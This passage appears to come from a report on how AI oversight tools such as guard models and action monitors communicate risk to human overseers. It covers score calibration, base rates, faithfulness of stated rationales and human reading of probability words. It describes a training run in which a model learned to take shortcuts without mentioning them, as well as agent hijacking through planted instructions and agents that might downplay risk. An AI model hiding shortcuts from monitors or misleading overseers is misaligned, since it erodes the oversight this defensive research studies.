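Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a guard's scores without retraining it. A developer collects examples with known answers, divides both logits by a number T, and chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on them. The guard then uses the same T for every new case. With T = 2, the difference of 3 between the logits in the earlier example becomes 1.5, and the probability falls from 95% to 82%. The larger logit stays larger, so the verdicts and the ranking of the cases don't change.

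Temperature scaling works better when the examples used to fit the temperature, T, come from the same source as the test prompts. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into one test and ran six general-purpose language models on it. All six were overconfident. Fitting T on half of the items reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one dataset and applied it to others, with much smaller gains. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard's ECE fell only from 28.6% to 26.0%. Using just 100 examples from the same source as those prompts reduced it to 19.9%.

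Faulkner and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they trained separate models to estimate the chance that a guard's decision was correct. On datasets left out of the training, the estimates were sometimes less well calibrated but could still rank decisions usefully. With the best rankings, the researchers could keep between 37.5% and 52% of a guard's decisions at an error rate of 15%. If people had to review the rest, they would be checking about half of the cases or more.

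Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the probability it gives each label. For each real input, the developer divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the blank input, then rescales the two results to add up to 100%. Llama Guard rated a blank prompt 75.5% safe and 24.5% unsafe. If it rated a real prompt 60% safe and 40% unsafe, the corrected figures would be 33% safe and 67% unsafe, so this method can change the verdict.

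In Liu and colleagues' tests, contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of six guard models. It reduced Llama Guard 2's ECE on jailbreak prompts from 59.6% to 35.0%. But it raised WildGuard's average on ordinary prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%, and MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Correcting a model's scores for its rating of a blank prompt seems to help or hurt depending on how many of the test prompts are harmful. WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 and turns a score of 1% into 67%. This reduced WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.2% or less on two datasets that contained only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on a dataset that was about two-thirds safe. A strong initial expectation of safety is reasonable when monitoring an agent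 whose actions are nearly all harmless, even if it may be a bias in a test full of harmful prompts.

### When harm is rare

Harmful examples are far more common in these benchmarks than in the actions an overseer would see. They make up between 13% and 100% of each dataset used by Liu and colleagues. Hu uses roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and the formula that turns LLaDA-Guard's output into a probability assumes that the two are equally common. A score calibrated on such data will be far too high when few actions are harmful.

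To correct it, first convert the score to odds. A score of 95% equals odds of 19 to 1. If half of the test examples were harmful, the odds before the tool looked at an example were 1 to 1, so the tool's evidence multiplied them by 19. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to 19 to 999:

19 / (19 + 999) = 1.9%

If the shared drive has no backup, its overseer should approve an action when the probability of harm is below 2%. A score of 95% falls just within the approval range once corrected, although the uncorrected score appears to warrant refusal. The next table shows the corrected values of other scores.

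| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | If 1 action in 100 is harmful | If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because dividing the logits by T moves a score of 95% toward 50% or 100% but never below 50%. The developer instead has to subtract a constant from the log odds. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, that constant is 6.9.

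Converting a safety score into a probability of harm requires knowing the base rate of harmful actions, which may differ between agents, projects and users. If a developer checks 10,000 actions and finds 10 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 per 10,000. A score of 95% could then correspond to a probability of harm anywhere from 0.9% to 3.4%, a range that includes the overseer's threshold.

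The correction also assumes that harmful actions in real use resemble the harmful test examples, and that harmless actions resemble the harmless ones. Some benchmarks deliberately include harmless prompts that sound dangerous. If an agent's everyday actions are more obviously harmless than those prompts, a high score is stronger evidence of harm than in the test, and 1.9% is too low. If attackers have learned to make harmful actions look routine, a low score is less reassuring than in the test.

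### The few measurements on agents' actions

Few published studies measure calibration on agents' actions. One is *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that examines an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The tool combines fixed rules with a risk score based on nine features of the plan, such as whether it includes irreversible steps. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the score's odds by one fitted number and adds another, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.5% to 1.3%.

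This is much lower than LLaDA-Guard's average of 8.8%, but the test used only 128 artificial plans, generated from the same nine templates as the training data. The score alone was also poor at detecting unsafe plans, with an F1 score of 55%, compared with 95% for the rules. It was more useful for deciding what to do after a rule had flagged a plan. If a plan broke exactly one critical rule, the tool blocked it when the score was at least 75% and otherwise asked the user to confirm. In the test, this changed 35 requests for confirmation into blocks, all of them correct.

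A much larger comparison, *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026), tested five AI judges on 5,219 records of agents' work but did not measure calibration. Although one of the judges, JEV, returns probabilities with its answers, the researchers converted each judge's risk grade from 1 to 5 into a verdict and compared the verdicts.

Their results do show the effect of the base rate. In one collection, where half of the records were unsafe, 89% of JEV's alarms were right. In another, where 22% were unsafe, 55% were right. The lower base rate alone would have reduced the figure to about 69%, so the second collection was probably harder as well. If one record in 1,000 were unsafe and JEV otherwise performed as it did on the first collection, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

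Evidence from chat messages may not apply to agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the violations in a hand-picked set while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with hidden instructions, it caught 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of harm by about 9 in the first test and about 5 in the second. A correction fitted on the first set would overstate the risk of flagged actions in the second.

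Other research on agents produces numbers that look like probabilities of harm but aren't. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts whether an agent will complete its task, but an agent can finish tidying a shared drive and still destroy files somebody wanted. *CORA* (2026) trains a risk score for each action of an agent that operates a phone. Because unsafe actions are rare, the training gives them extra weight, which pushes the scores above the true probabilities. The system then uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps harm within a set limit. The threshold can produce a sound verdict, but an overseer who read the raw score as a probability would overestimate the danger.

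### Confidence that a model states in words or numbers

Many oversight tools are general-purpose language models, so their developers can ask them for a probability. The evidence on whether this works comes mostly from models that judge text or answer questions.

In Hu's test, stated confidence was better calibrated than computed confidence for every model that had both, even though the models could state it only on a scale of 1 to 10. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a similar pattern when a model judged which of two answers was better. Over 490 pairs, the average gap between probability and outcome, weighting each bin equally, was 12 percentage points for stated probabilities and 27 for computed ones. Most of the computed probabilities were below 20% or above 80%. The paper's explanation is that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence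 after it has committed to an answer.

The calibration was still poor. In the same experiment, when the model stated a probability of about 69% that the first answer was better, that answer won only 46% of the time. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured an ECE of 39% to 47% for GPT-4o, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence.

The problem persists in newer and more capable models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Larger model size and more reasoning generally helped, and two models did better than the human tester.

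In a more extreme case, from mathematics, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of settling 87 open conjectures with its results. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between probability and outcome) was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

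Still, a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. Scores like these could help an overseer decide which actions to examine first, but they would be badly misleading in the approval rule. A developer might be able to correct them with labelled examples, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of AI judges' confidence don't test whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

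### Why a low average error can mislead an overseer

A tool can have a low ECE without detecting anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a forecast that always equals the base rate, which is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. If 0.5% of an agent's actions are harmful, a tool that scores every action 0.5% has an ECE of zero. A tool that scores every action 0% would let every harmful action through, yet its ECE would be only 0.5%, far lower than LLaDA-Guard's. Of the five models that Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE missed the most harmful content (54%).

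ECE also weights each bin by the number of cases in it, so the few cases an overseer sees hardly affect the result. Suppose a tool scores 10,000 actions and sends 20 of them to a person, each with a score of 90%, but only two of the 20 are harmful. The scores that person relies on are 80 percentage points too high, but this adds only 0.16 percentage points to the ECE.

The bins are also too wide. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, a common choice, so everything to which a guard gives a 0% to 6.7% probability of being harmful falls into one bin, which includes the overseer's threshold of 2%. If a tool gave a score of 0.1% to actions with a true risk of 6%, and a score of 6% to actions with a true risk of 0.1%, the overseer would approve the riskier actions and refuse the safer ones. The errors could still cancel out and leave the ECE at zero.

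Narrower bins would help, but they need a lot of data. To be 95% confident that actions scored 0.1% are harmful no more than 0.1% of the time, a developer would have to check about 3,000 of them and find none harmful. Few firms will have that many examples of actions that could destroy a customer database. ECE also gives a wrong score the same weight whether the action affects a customer database or a scratch file.

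## Benchmark tests of whether the stated reasons are correct

Suppose an oversight tool blocks the deletion of the old drafts and reports: "Breaks rule 4. The folder is outside the project, and a colleague opened it yesterday." This reason can be wrong in three ways. Rule 4 may not exist, or may not apply to this deletion. The facts may be false, for example if nobody has opened the folder for a year. Or the rule and the facts may be right, but the tool may have blocked the command because it contained the word "delete" and produced a plausible explanation afterwards. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the output.

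The stated rule and facts matter for the current decision, but faithfulness matters more for later ones, because it shows whether the stated reasons are what the tool actually responds to. For example, a tool that actually reacts to the word "delete" will miss a command that overwrites the same files with blanks, even if its earlier explanations were sensible.

Most benchmarks check only whether the verdict was right. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that tests of guard models should also check whether the rationale is based on the policy and whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

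### ShieldAgent: turning a policy into checkable rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, presented a tool that checks the actions of agents that use websites. Much of its work happens before the agent starts:

1. A language model extracts individual policies from documents such as a company handbook, and records each one's definitions, scope and source.
2. The model translates each policy into a logical rule made of statements that are either true or false. Rule 4 would need two, "the action deletes a file" and "the file is outside the project folder", and would forbid both from being true at once.
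3. The model rewrites vague rules, splits compound ones and merges duplicates. Experts can then correct the result.
4. The software groups the rules by the kind of action they restrict, so that a deletion is compared only with the rules on deletions.

When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that kind of action, gathers evidence to mark each statement true or false, and runs code that tests each rule. It returns a verdict, a list of broken rules and a written explanation.

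ShieldAgent can list a broken rule and still judge the action safe, because each rule has a weight learned from examples. The weights are needed because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute would block too many harmless actions. An overseer who saw only the cited rule wouldn't know how much that rule had affected the verdict.

Chen and colleagues attacked web agents to make them break rules, then tested ShieldAgent on records of what the agents did. Human annotators reviewed which rules the agent broke in each record, so the test could measure the reasons separately from the verdicts. The table compares ShieldAgent with three other methods, and the ranges cover two kinds of attack.

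| Method | Verdicts right | Harmless records flagged | Broken rules named | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o checks one rule at a time | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier tool | 81–85% | 11–14% | 56–70% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

When GPT-4o read the whole policy, about three-quarters of its verdicts were right, but it named less than a third of the broken rules. If half of the records were unsafe, these figures imply that it flagged 54–58% of the unsafe ones, so it probably raised many correct alarms without naming the right rule. ShieldAgent did better on both measures, but its lead was much larger in naming the broken rules.

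The share of broken rules that a tool names measures recall, which doesn't penalise false citations. A tool that cited every rule every time would score 100%. The method that checked one rule at a time, for example, flagged a record whenever it marked any rule as broken, so it must have cited at least one rule wrongly in each of the 15–18% of harmless records it flagged.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: reading the policy at run time

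A developer can also give a language model the policy in ordinary language, without translating it into logic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that anyone can download, works this way. The developer sends the model the policy and the text to be judged. The model reasons through the policy in writing and then gives a label, and the developer can read both the reasoning and the label. The developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where an explainable label matters more than a fast one.

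OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores of 79% to 83% on two public sets of chat messages. In a harder internal test, the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model did so 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. This strict measure makes small error rates look large. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

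Getting the label right under each policy is close to knowing which policy a text breaks, but OpenAI didn't score whether the model cited the right clause. It warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. An overseer could therefore see a correct label next to a rule that isn't in the firm's policy.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested the citations themselves. They paired 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with policies of about 20 rules each, and asked models for the exact set of broken rules. The policies came in three levels of difficulty, which are easy to picture on the shared drive:

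- At the simplest level, each rule stands alone, but some are distractors. "Do not share files outside the firm" concerns files, but a deletion doesn't break it.
- At the middle level, rules depend on one another. Rule 4 might have an exception for folders whose owner has asked for the deletion, and the exception might itself require a backup. Another rule might demand a second person's agreement if the folder contains contracts.
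- At the hardest level, the policy has the same structure but uses invented concepts, so a model can't fall back on what it already knows about safety.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, found the exact set of rules in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases at the three levels. A list with one rule missing counted as a failure, so most of the individual citations may still have been right. Newer models may do better. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% should concern firms, because real policies have many exceptions. A tool may correctly report that a deletion breaks rule 4 but overlook the exception that permits it.

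Sometimes a policy's wording leaves it unclear whether a rule applies. *NOMOS* (2026) converts written policies into automatic checks on an agent's actions. One clause in its tests required confirmation, which could mean confirming each action separately or confirming a batch together. Without the checks, a retail agent completed 41.0% of its tasks without breaking a rule if each action needed its own confirmation, and 47.1% if one confirmation could cover a batch. With the checks, it completed 47.8% on either reading, an improvement of 6.8 percentage points on the first reading but only 0.7 on the second.

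### GuardReasoner: explanations in free text

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained guard models to explain their verdicts in their own words, without a policy to cite. To create the training data, they gave GPT-4o about 127,000 examples with the correct labels and asked it to write the reasoning steps, so its explanations justified answers it had already been given.

In the next stage of training, the guard produced several answers to each example. If some of its verdicts were right and others wrong, the researchers trained it to prefer the answers with correct verdicts, including their reasoning. This procedure did not separately check the reasoning, so it could reinforce bad reasons that came with correct verdicts.

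The largest GuardReasoner model had an average F1 score of 84.1%, compared with 63.3% for Llama Guard 3. Those scores measure only the verdicts. The closest thing to a test of the explanations was when three annotators relabelled cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark, after seeing its verdict and explanation for each. With the corrected labels, its F1 score on harmful prompts rose from 81.1% to 89.9%.

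Some of the original labels were surely wrong, and the explanations may have helped the annotators notice. But relabelling only the disagreements could hardly have lowered GuardReasoner's score. No comparison group relabelled the same cases without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the annotators corrected real mistakes or were persuaded by well-written but wrong explanations.

*AdaGuard* (2026) takes a more direct approach and grades the reasoning itself on several scales from 1 to 5. One scale measures whether the reasoning identifies the specific fact that decides the case. For the old drafts, "deleting files can be risky" would score low, and "this folder is outside the project" would score high. Another scale measures how faithfully the reasoning follows the policy. Reasoning gets the lowest grade if it applies a rule that isn't in the policy or ignores one that clearly is.

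The facts in a rationale also need checking, especially if they come from the model's memory rather than its input. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's larger safeguard model answered 14% correctly and 82% incorrectly without internet access. An overseer has more reason to trust "the path is outside the project", which the tool can read from the command, than "this program always keeps its own backup", which it has to recall from memory.

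### Whether the reason produced the verdict

*RFEval* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if it is consistent with the answer and also influences it. Researchers can test for influence by inserting altered reasoning and checking whether the model's later reasoning or answer changes. If a guard model still answers "unsafe" after researchers insert an argument for "safe" into its reasoning, that argument had little influence on the verdict.

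In a related test of guard models, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on GuardReasoner's data, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 scores were 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Liu, Gao and colleagues had attributed a gain of about 6 points at this model size to the reasoning, but the gain disappeared in Na's controlled comparison.

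Na also had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again and found that the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier could read the verdict from the model's internal state near the start of the reasoning, almost as confidently as at the end. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) similarly reports that rewriting the reasoning of a guard that handles both text and images changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

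These results suggest that the guards often decide first and explain later, but they don't prove it. Consistent verdicts could also come from sound reasoning, just as someone who adds up a column of figures five times should get the same total each time. The early internal state is better evidence, although in an easy case the answer may be obvious from the start for the same reason the model later gives. Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores.

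Agents' actions may be harder to judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second stage, which reasons step by step, overturned most of the first stage's wrongful blocks. The two stages also have different instructions, so the reasoning may not account for all of these reversals.

A rationale that a tool produces after deciding can still be true. For example, the folder is outside the project even if something else caused the block. The overseer should check whether the rationale is true, but shouldn't assume that it describes how the tool works or predicts how the tool will handle the next deletion.

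Training can make written reasoning less faithful. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's findings. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

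- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, if the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

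The experiment tested a model doing tasks, but the same thing could happen to an oversight tool explaining its verdicts. If a developer rewards rationales that reviewers like, the tool may learn to write acceptable reasons while its verdicts still depend on something else. OpenAI avoided putting this kind of pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, and it gives this as the reason for the invented content. Developers may have to choose between reasoning that is untidy and reasoning that looks better than it is. They could avoid this choice by not training the reasoning to please reviewers and having separate software check the cited rule and facts before the overseer sees them.

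### How mistakes come to light

Detecting a wrong score takes many cases, whereas a wrong citation can be detected from just one. Even if a score of 7% is exactly right, a firm that follows up 100 deletions with that score should expect between 2 and 12 to be harmful. Distinguishing a true rate of 7% from one of 10% would take several hundred cases.

An overseer can check only the citations that the tool includes in its report. If a deletion breaks rules 4 and 9 and the tool cites only rule 4, the citation passes every check, but the overseer won't learn that the deletion also broke rule 9. GPT-4o failed to name 68% of the broken rules when it read the whole policy, and anyone who checked only its citations would miss these omissions. If the tool reports "allow" without a reason, the overseer has nothing to check.

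Like badly calibrated scores, unfaithful reasons are hard to detect from a single report, because a developer can't tell from it what caused the verdict. Over many reports, a developer can look for cases where the same reason applies but the verdict differs. If the tool blocks the deletion of the old drafts and the stated reason is that they are outside the project, but it allows ten other deletions outside the project, the folder's location can't be the whole explanation.

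### Harms that no rule covers

An agent that deletes the firm's only copy of a contract from inside the project folder doesn't break rule 4. A tool that reports only broken rules would report nothing, just as it would for an action that the policy expressly permits. *VEPA* (2026) describes a rule-based guard that distinguishes these cases by abstaining when no rule applies. The message "no rule applies" is useful to an overseer because it means that the tool hasn't assessed the action.

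The benchmarks provide little evidence of how common such gaps are. Chen and colleagues designed each attack to break at least one of the rules they had extracted, so there was always a rule for ShieldAgent to find. Its recall of about 90% is the share of known rules it found, not the share of all harms. *NOMOS* counts a task as safe if the agent completes it without breaking any clause that the software has encoded. Agents broke such a clause in 52 of 239 completed retail tasks without the checks and in 11 of 229 with them. That is a large improvement, but in both figures a task would count as safe if the only harm it caused was one that no encoded clause mentions.

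Of the seven risk categories in the test, ShieldAgent's verdicts were least accurate on hallucination (86–87%), where the agent makes something up. Chen and colleagues explain that detecting these cases often takes knowledge from outside the policy.

Free-text tools are less restricted. GuardReasoner can name a kind of harm that is not on any list, and a similar tool could warn that no other copy of the contract exists. The overseer would then have to check the fact and judge its importance without a clause to compare it with. A score can also cover harms that the rules leave out, if the tool was trained on past losses. An overseer who saw a high score with no cited rule would know that something may be wrong that the policy's writers didn't foresee.

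One remedy is to add a rule after each failure, but *VEPA* points out that a new rule can conflict with existing ones or overturn decisions that the old policy got right. For example, after losing the contract, the firm might forbid deleting any PDF. The tool would then block the routine removal of PDFs that software can regenerate, and it would correctly cite the new rule each time. Rerunning past cases before adopting a rule would show how many correct decisions it changes.

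### Rationales built on the agent's own account

The easiest source of facts for an oversight tool is often the agent it oversees. Suppose the agent writes, "These drafts are duplicates, and the user has confirmed that they can go." If the tool accepts this, it may report "allow: removes duplicates with the user's consent". The tool has only repeated the agent's claim, but the overseer appears to have two sources for it. If the drafts aren't duplicates, the stated reason is wrong, even though it cites the right rule, follows from the stated facts and may be faithful, since the claim did produce the verdict.

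Google's training run shows that an agent's own account of its reasoning is an unreliable way to detect problems. By the end of the run, a tool that checked the model's written reasoning for shortcuts would have missed at least 36.4% of them, because the model didn't mention them.

What a tool can observe directly also affects how many broken rules it identifies. ShieldAgent identified 92.7% of them when the attack was hidden in a web page and 87.5% when it was planted in the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues attribute the general pattern to a guard having access to the page but not to the inside of the agent.

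Claude Code's designers avoid this problem by withholding the agent's commentary from the classifier. For the old drafts, a tool could compare the files to see whether they are duplicates, and search the user's messages for the confirmation. An approval screen could show the overseer the same records. If the tool can't verify a claim, it can at least attribute it to the agent, as in "the agent reports that these are duplicates", so that the overseer knows what still needs checking.

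## Experiments on how people understand numbers, words and categories of risk

Even an accurate report can lead to a bad decision if the overseer misunderstands it. Psychologists have studied how people read statements of risk in climate reports, intelligence assessments, weather forecasts and predictions that a patient will become violent. None of the experiments in this section involved AI agents. Most participants judged only a few cases and had time to think, while an overseer may face hundreds of prompts a day and so may do worse.

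### How readers interpret words such as "likely"

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the report's author expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

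Some organisations try to prevent such misunderstandings by defining their terms. For its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined "likely" as a probability above 66%, "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. In a study by Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, 223 people read sentences based on the report and estimated the probabilities the IPCC meant. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%.

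Letting some readers open a table of the official definitions whenever they liked helped only a little. Printing the numbers next to the words worked better, reducing the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33% without the numbers and 17% with them, still well above the official limit of 10%. Some of the sentences contained double negatives, such as heat waves being "very unlikely" not to become more frequent, which may have confused people. Even so, the result matters for oversight tools, which mostly describe low probabilities. A tool that called a risk of 7% "very unlikely" would be following the IPCC's definition, but without the numbers, half of these readers would have understood 33% or more.

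Researchers later repeated the experiment in 24 countries. Fordham University reports that most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that participants interpreted the most extreme words correctly twice as often when the words came with numbers.

Words for probability may be unnecessary when a forecast gives a numerical range. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested terms from NATO's intelligence reports, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Their 1,202 participants read a forecast about civilians in a humanitarian crisis, with the probability given as a word, a range or both. Among people who had seen NATO's definitions beforehand, 40% of those given only the word made an estimate within the intended range, compared with 69% of those given only the range and 69% of those given both.

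With words alone, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. One reason is that 37% of these participants answered almost exactly 50%, perhaps because they didn't know what to say. Words still did worse than numbers after Mandel and Irwin excluded these people. But 31% of the people who were shown the range also gave an estimate outside it, so some of the errors must come from inattention or misunderstanding the question.

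Better definitions of these words might help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) point out that organisations have tested only a few of these word lists on readers. The researchers developed methods for basing the definitions on evidence.

Words also convey recommendations more clearly than numbers do. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, and that the opposite is true of numbers. "It's unlikely that anyone needs these drafts" sounds like advice to delete them, and "there's a chance that someone needs these drafts" sounds like advice to keep them, although both could describe a risk of 7%. A tool that reports risk in words may therefore give a verdict that its designers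 didn't intend.

People can also exploit vague words. In two experiments, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) found that people with an incentive to persuade were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers, and that their readers were persuaded. This could matter in Codex and Claude Code, where the agent requesting permission may also describe the risk. The experiments tested people, so they don't show that language models do the same. But it is harder for an agent to play down a risk if the overseer can see a number from a separate tool.

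### What rounding costs

A tool that reports "low", "medium" or "high" is rounding its score. Friedman and colleagues measured how much information rounding loses, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in a tournament about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much the Brier score (the average squared error) rose. The table gives the median increase across the questions, for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2% in each year.

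| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, as US intelligence agencies defined them in 2015 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10% |
| Three of equal width | 7% | 55% |
| Two of equal width | 22% | 142% |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. With only two categories, the 2% is rounded to 25% and the error becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as large.

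Ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy when their forecasts were sorted into seven equal categories, but those categories would be too wide for an oversight tool. The lowest runs from 0% to 14%, so scores of 0.1%, 7% and 13% would all look the same, and nearly all of an agent's actions would fall in it. An overseer without a backup of the old drafts couldn't tell which actions were below the 2% threshold. The 2015 intelligence scale has the same problem because its lowest category ends at 5%. A tool that reports categories should put their boundaries at the thresholds its overseers use.

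Precise scores are also less useful if they are overconfident. For forecasts between 0% and 14%, rounding increased the average error by 3.4% but reduced the median error by 0.5%. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, rounding these forecasts improved both the average and the median. Some forecasters had evidently been too sure that things wouldn't happen, and rounding moved their forecasts away from zero. Many guard models are overconfident too, so rounding their scores might do little harm until a developer has recalibrated them.

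This study measures how much information is lost by rounding forecasts, not whether rounding leads to worse decisions, because nobody had to act on the forecasts. The loan officers in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did have to act, and they did slightly better with a simple cutoff than with a probability.

### Decisions with a probability, a plain forecast or advice

Weather experiments come closer to an overseer's job, because participants make the same kind of choice many times and lose money when they choose badly. In LeClerc's (2014) dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 120 simulated winter nights, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or save the money and risk a $6,000 penalty if it froze. They could win a few real dollars by managing their budget well.

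The approval rule applies here too. Salting needlessly wastes $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze costs $5,000 more than salting would have, so the threshold is 1,000 / (1,000 + 5,000), or about 17%.

All participants saw a forecast temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw only that, a second also saw the probability of freezing, such as "20% chance", and a third saw the same probability as "20 out of 100 days like this". A fourth group got advice from a decision aid, which recommended salting whenever the probability was 17% or more. The four groups correspond roughly to overseers with no tool, a score, a score written as a frequency, and a verdict based on exactly the right threshold.

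| Information added to the forecast | Average expected loss per night, compared with the best possible choices |
|---|---|
| None | $330 |
| Advice | $293 |
| Probability | $223 |
| Frequency | $205 |

The advice group would have lost nothing by this measure if they had followed the advice. But the $37 difference between them and the plain-forecast group was not statistically significant. Both groups with numbers did significantly better than the plain-forecast group.

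These figures come from the half of the participants who started with the more accurate forecasts. For those who started with less accurate ones, the form of the report made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. If overseers react the same way, a better display may not help a tool that was unreliable in its first weeks.

The numbers had one clear weakness, which appeared when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting. In that range, people who saw the percentage failed to salt 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who got advice. When LeClerc asked participants about their strategies, those who named a cutoff for salting put it at 31% on average if they had seen percentages, and at 27 out of 100 if they had seen frequencies. Of the 155 people who saw numbers, only two described comparing the cost of salting with the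 penalty.

Overseers could easily make the same mistake with the old drafts. A risk of 7% looks small, so someone who doesn't work out the threshold may approve the deletion without making a backup. An overseer given a probability score still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which most of these participants did badly.

In a second experiment, LeClerc tried explaining the advice. One group's instructions derived the 17% threshold step by step, and another's explained that salting on nights when it doesn't freeze still pays off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved people's decisions or their trust in the forecasts. But both explained the general rule without giving any facts about the particular night, so the experiment provides little evidence about case-specific reasons like "a colleague opened this folder yesterday".

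### What false alarms do to advice

When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a good adviser has to give many false alarms. In the first experiment's more accurate 60-night block, the decision aid recommended salting on 42 nights, and it didn't freeze on 25 of those. Participants followed the advice for only three nights on average before abandoning it.

It might then help to warn less often, so that people take each warning more seriously. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a test of this with 388 students. The penalty was now $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of freezing. The decision aid recommended salting from 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and half of the groups with advice also saw the probability of freezing. The table shows the average expected cost per night.

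| Aid recommends salting from | False alarms, as a share of warnings | Cost of always obeying | Actual cost with advice alone | Actual cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $963 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $920 | $1,050 | $991 |
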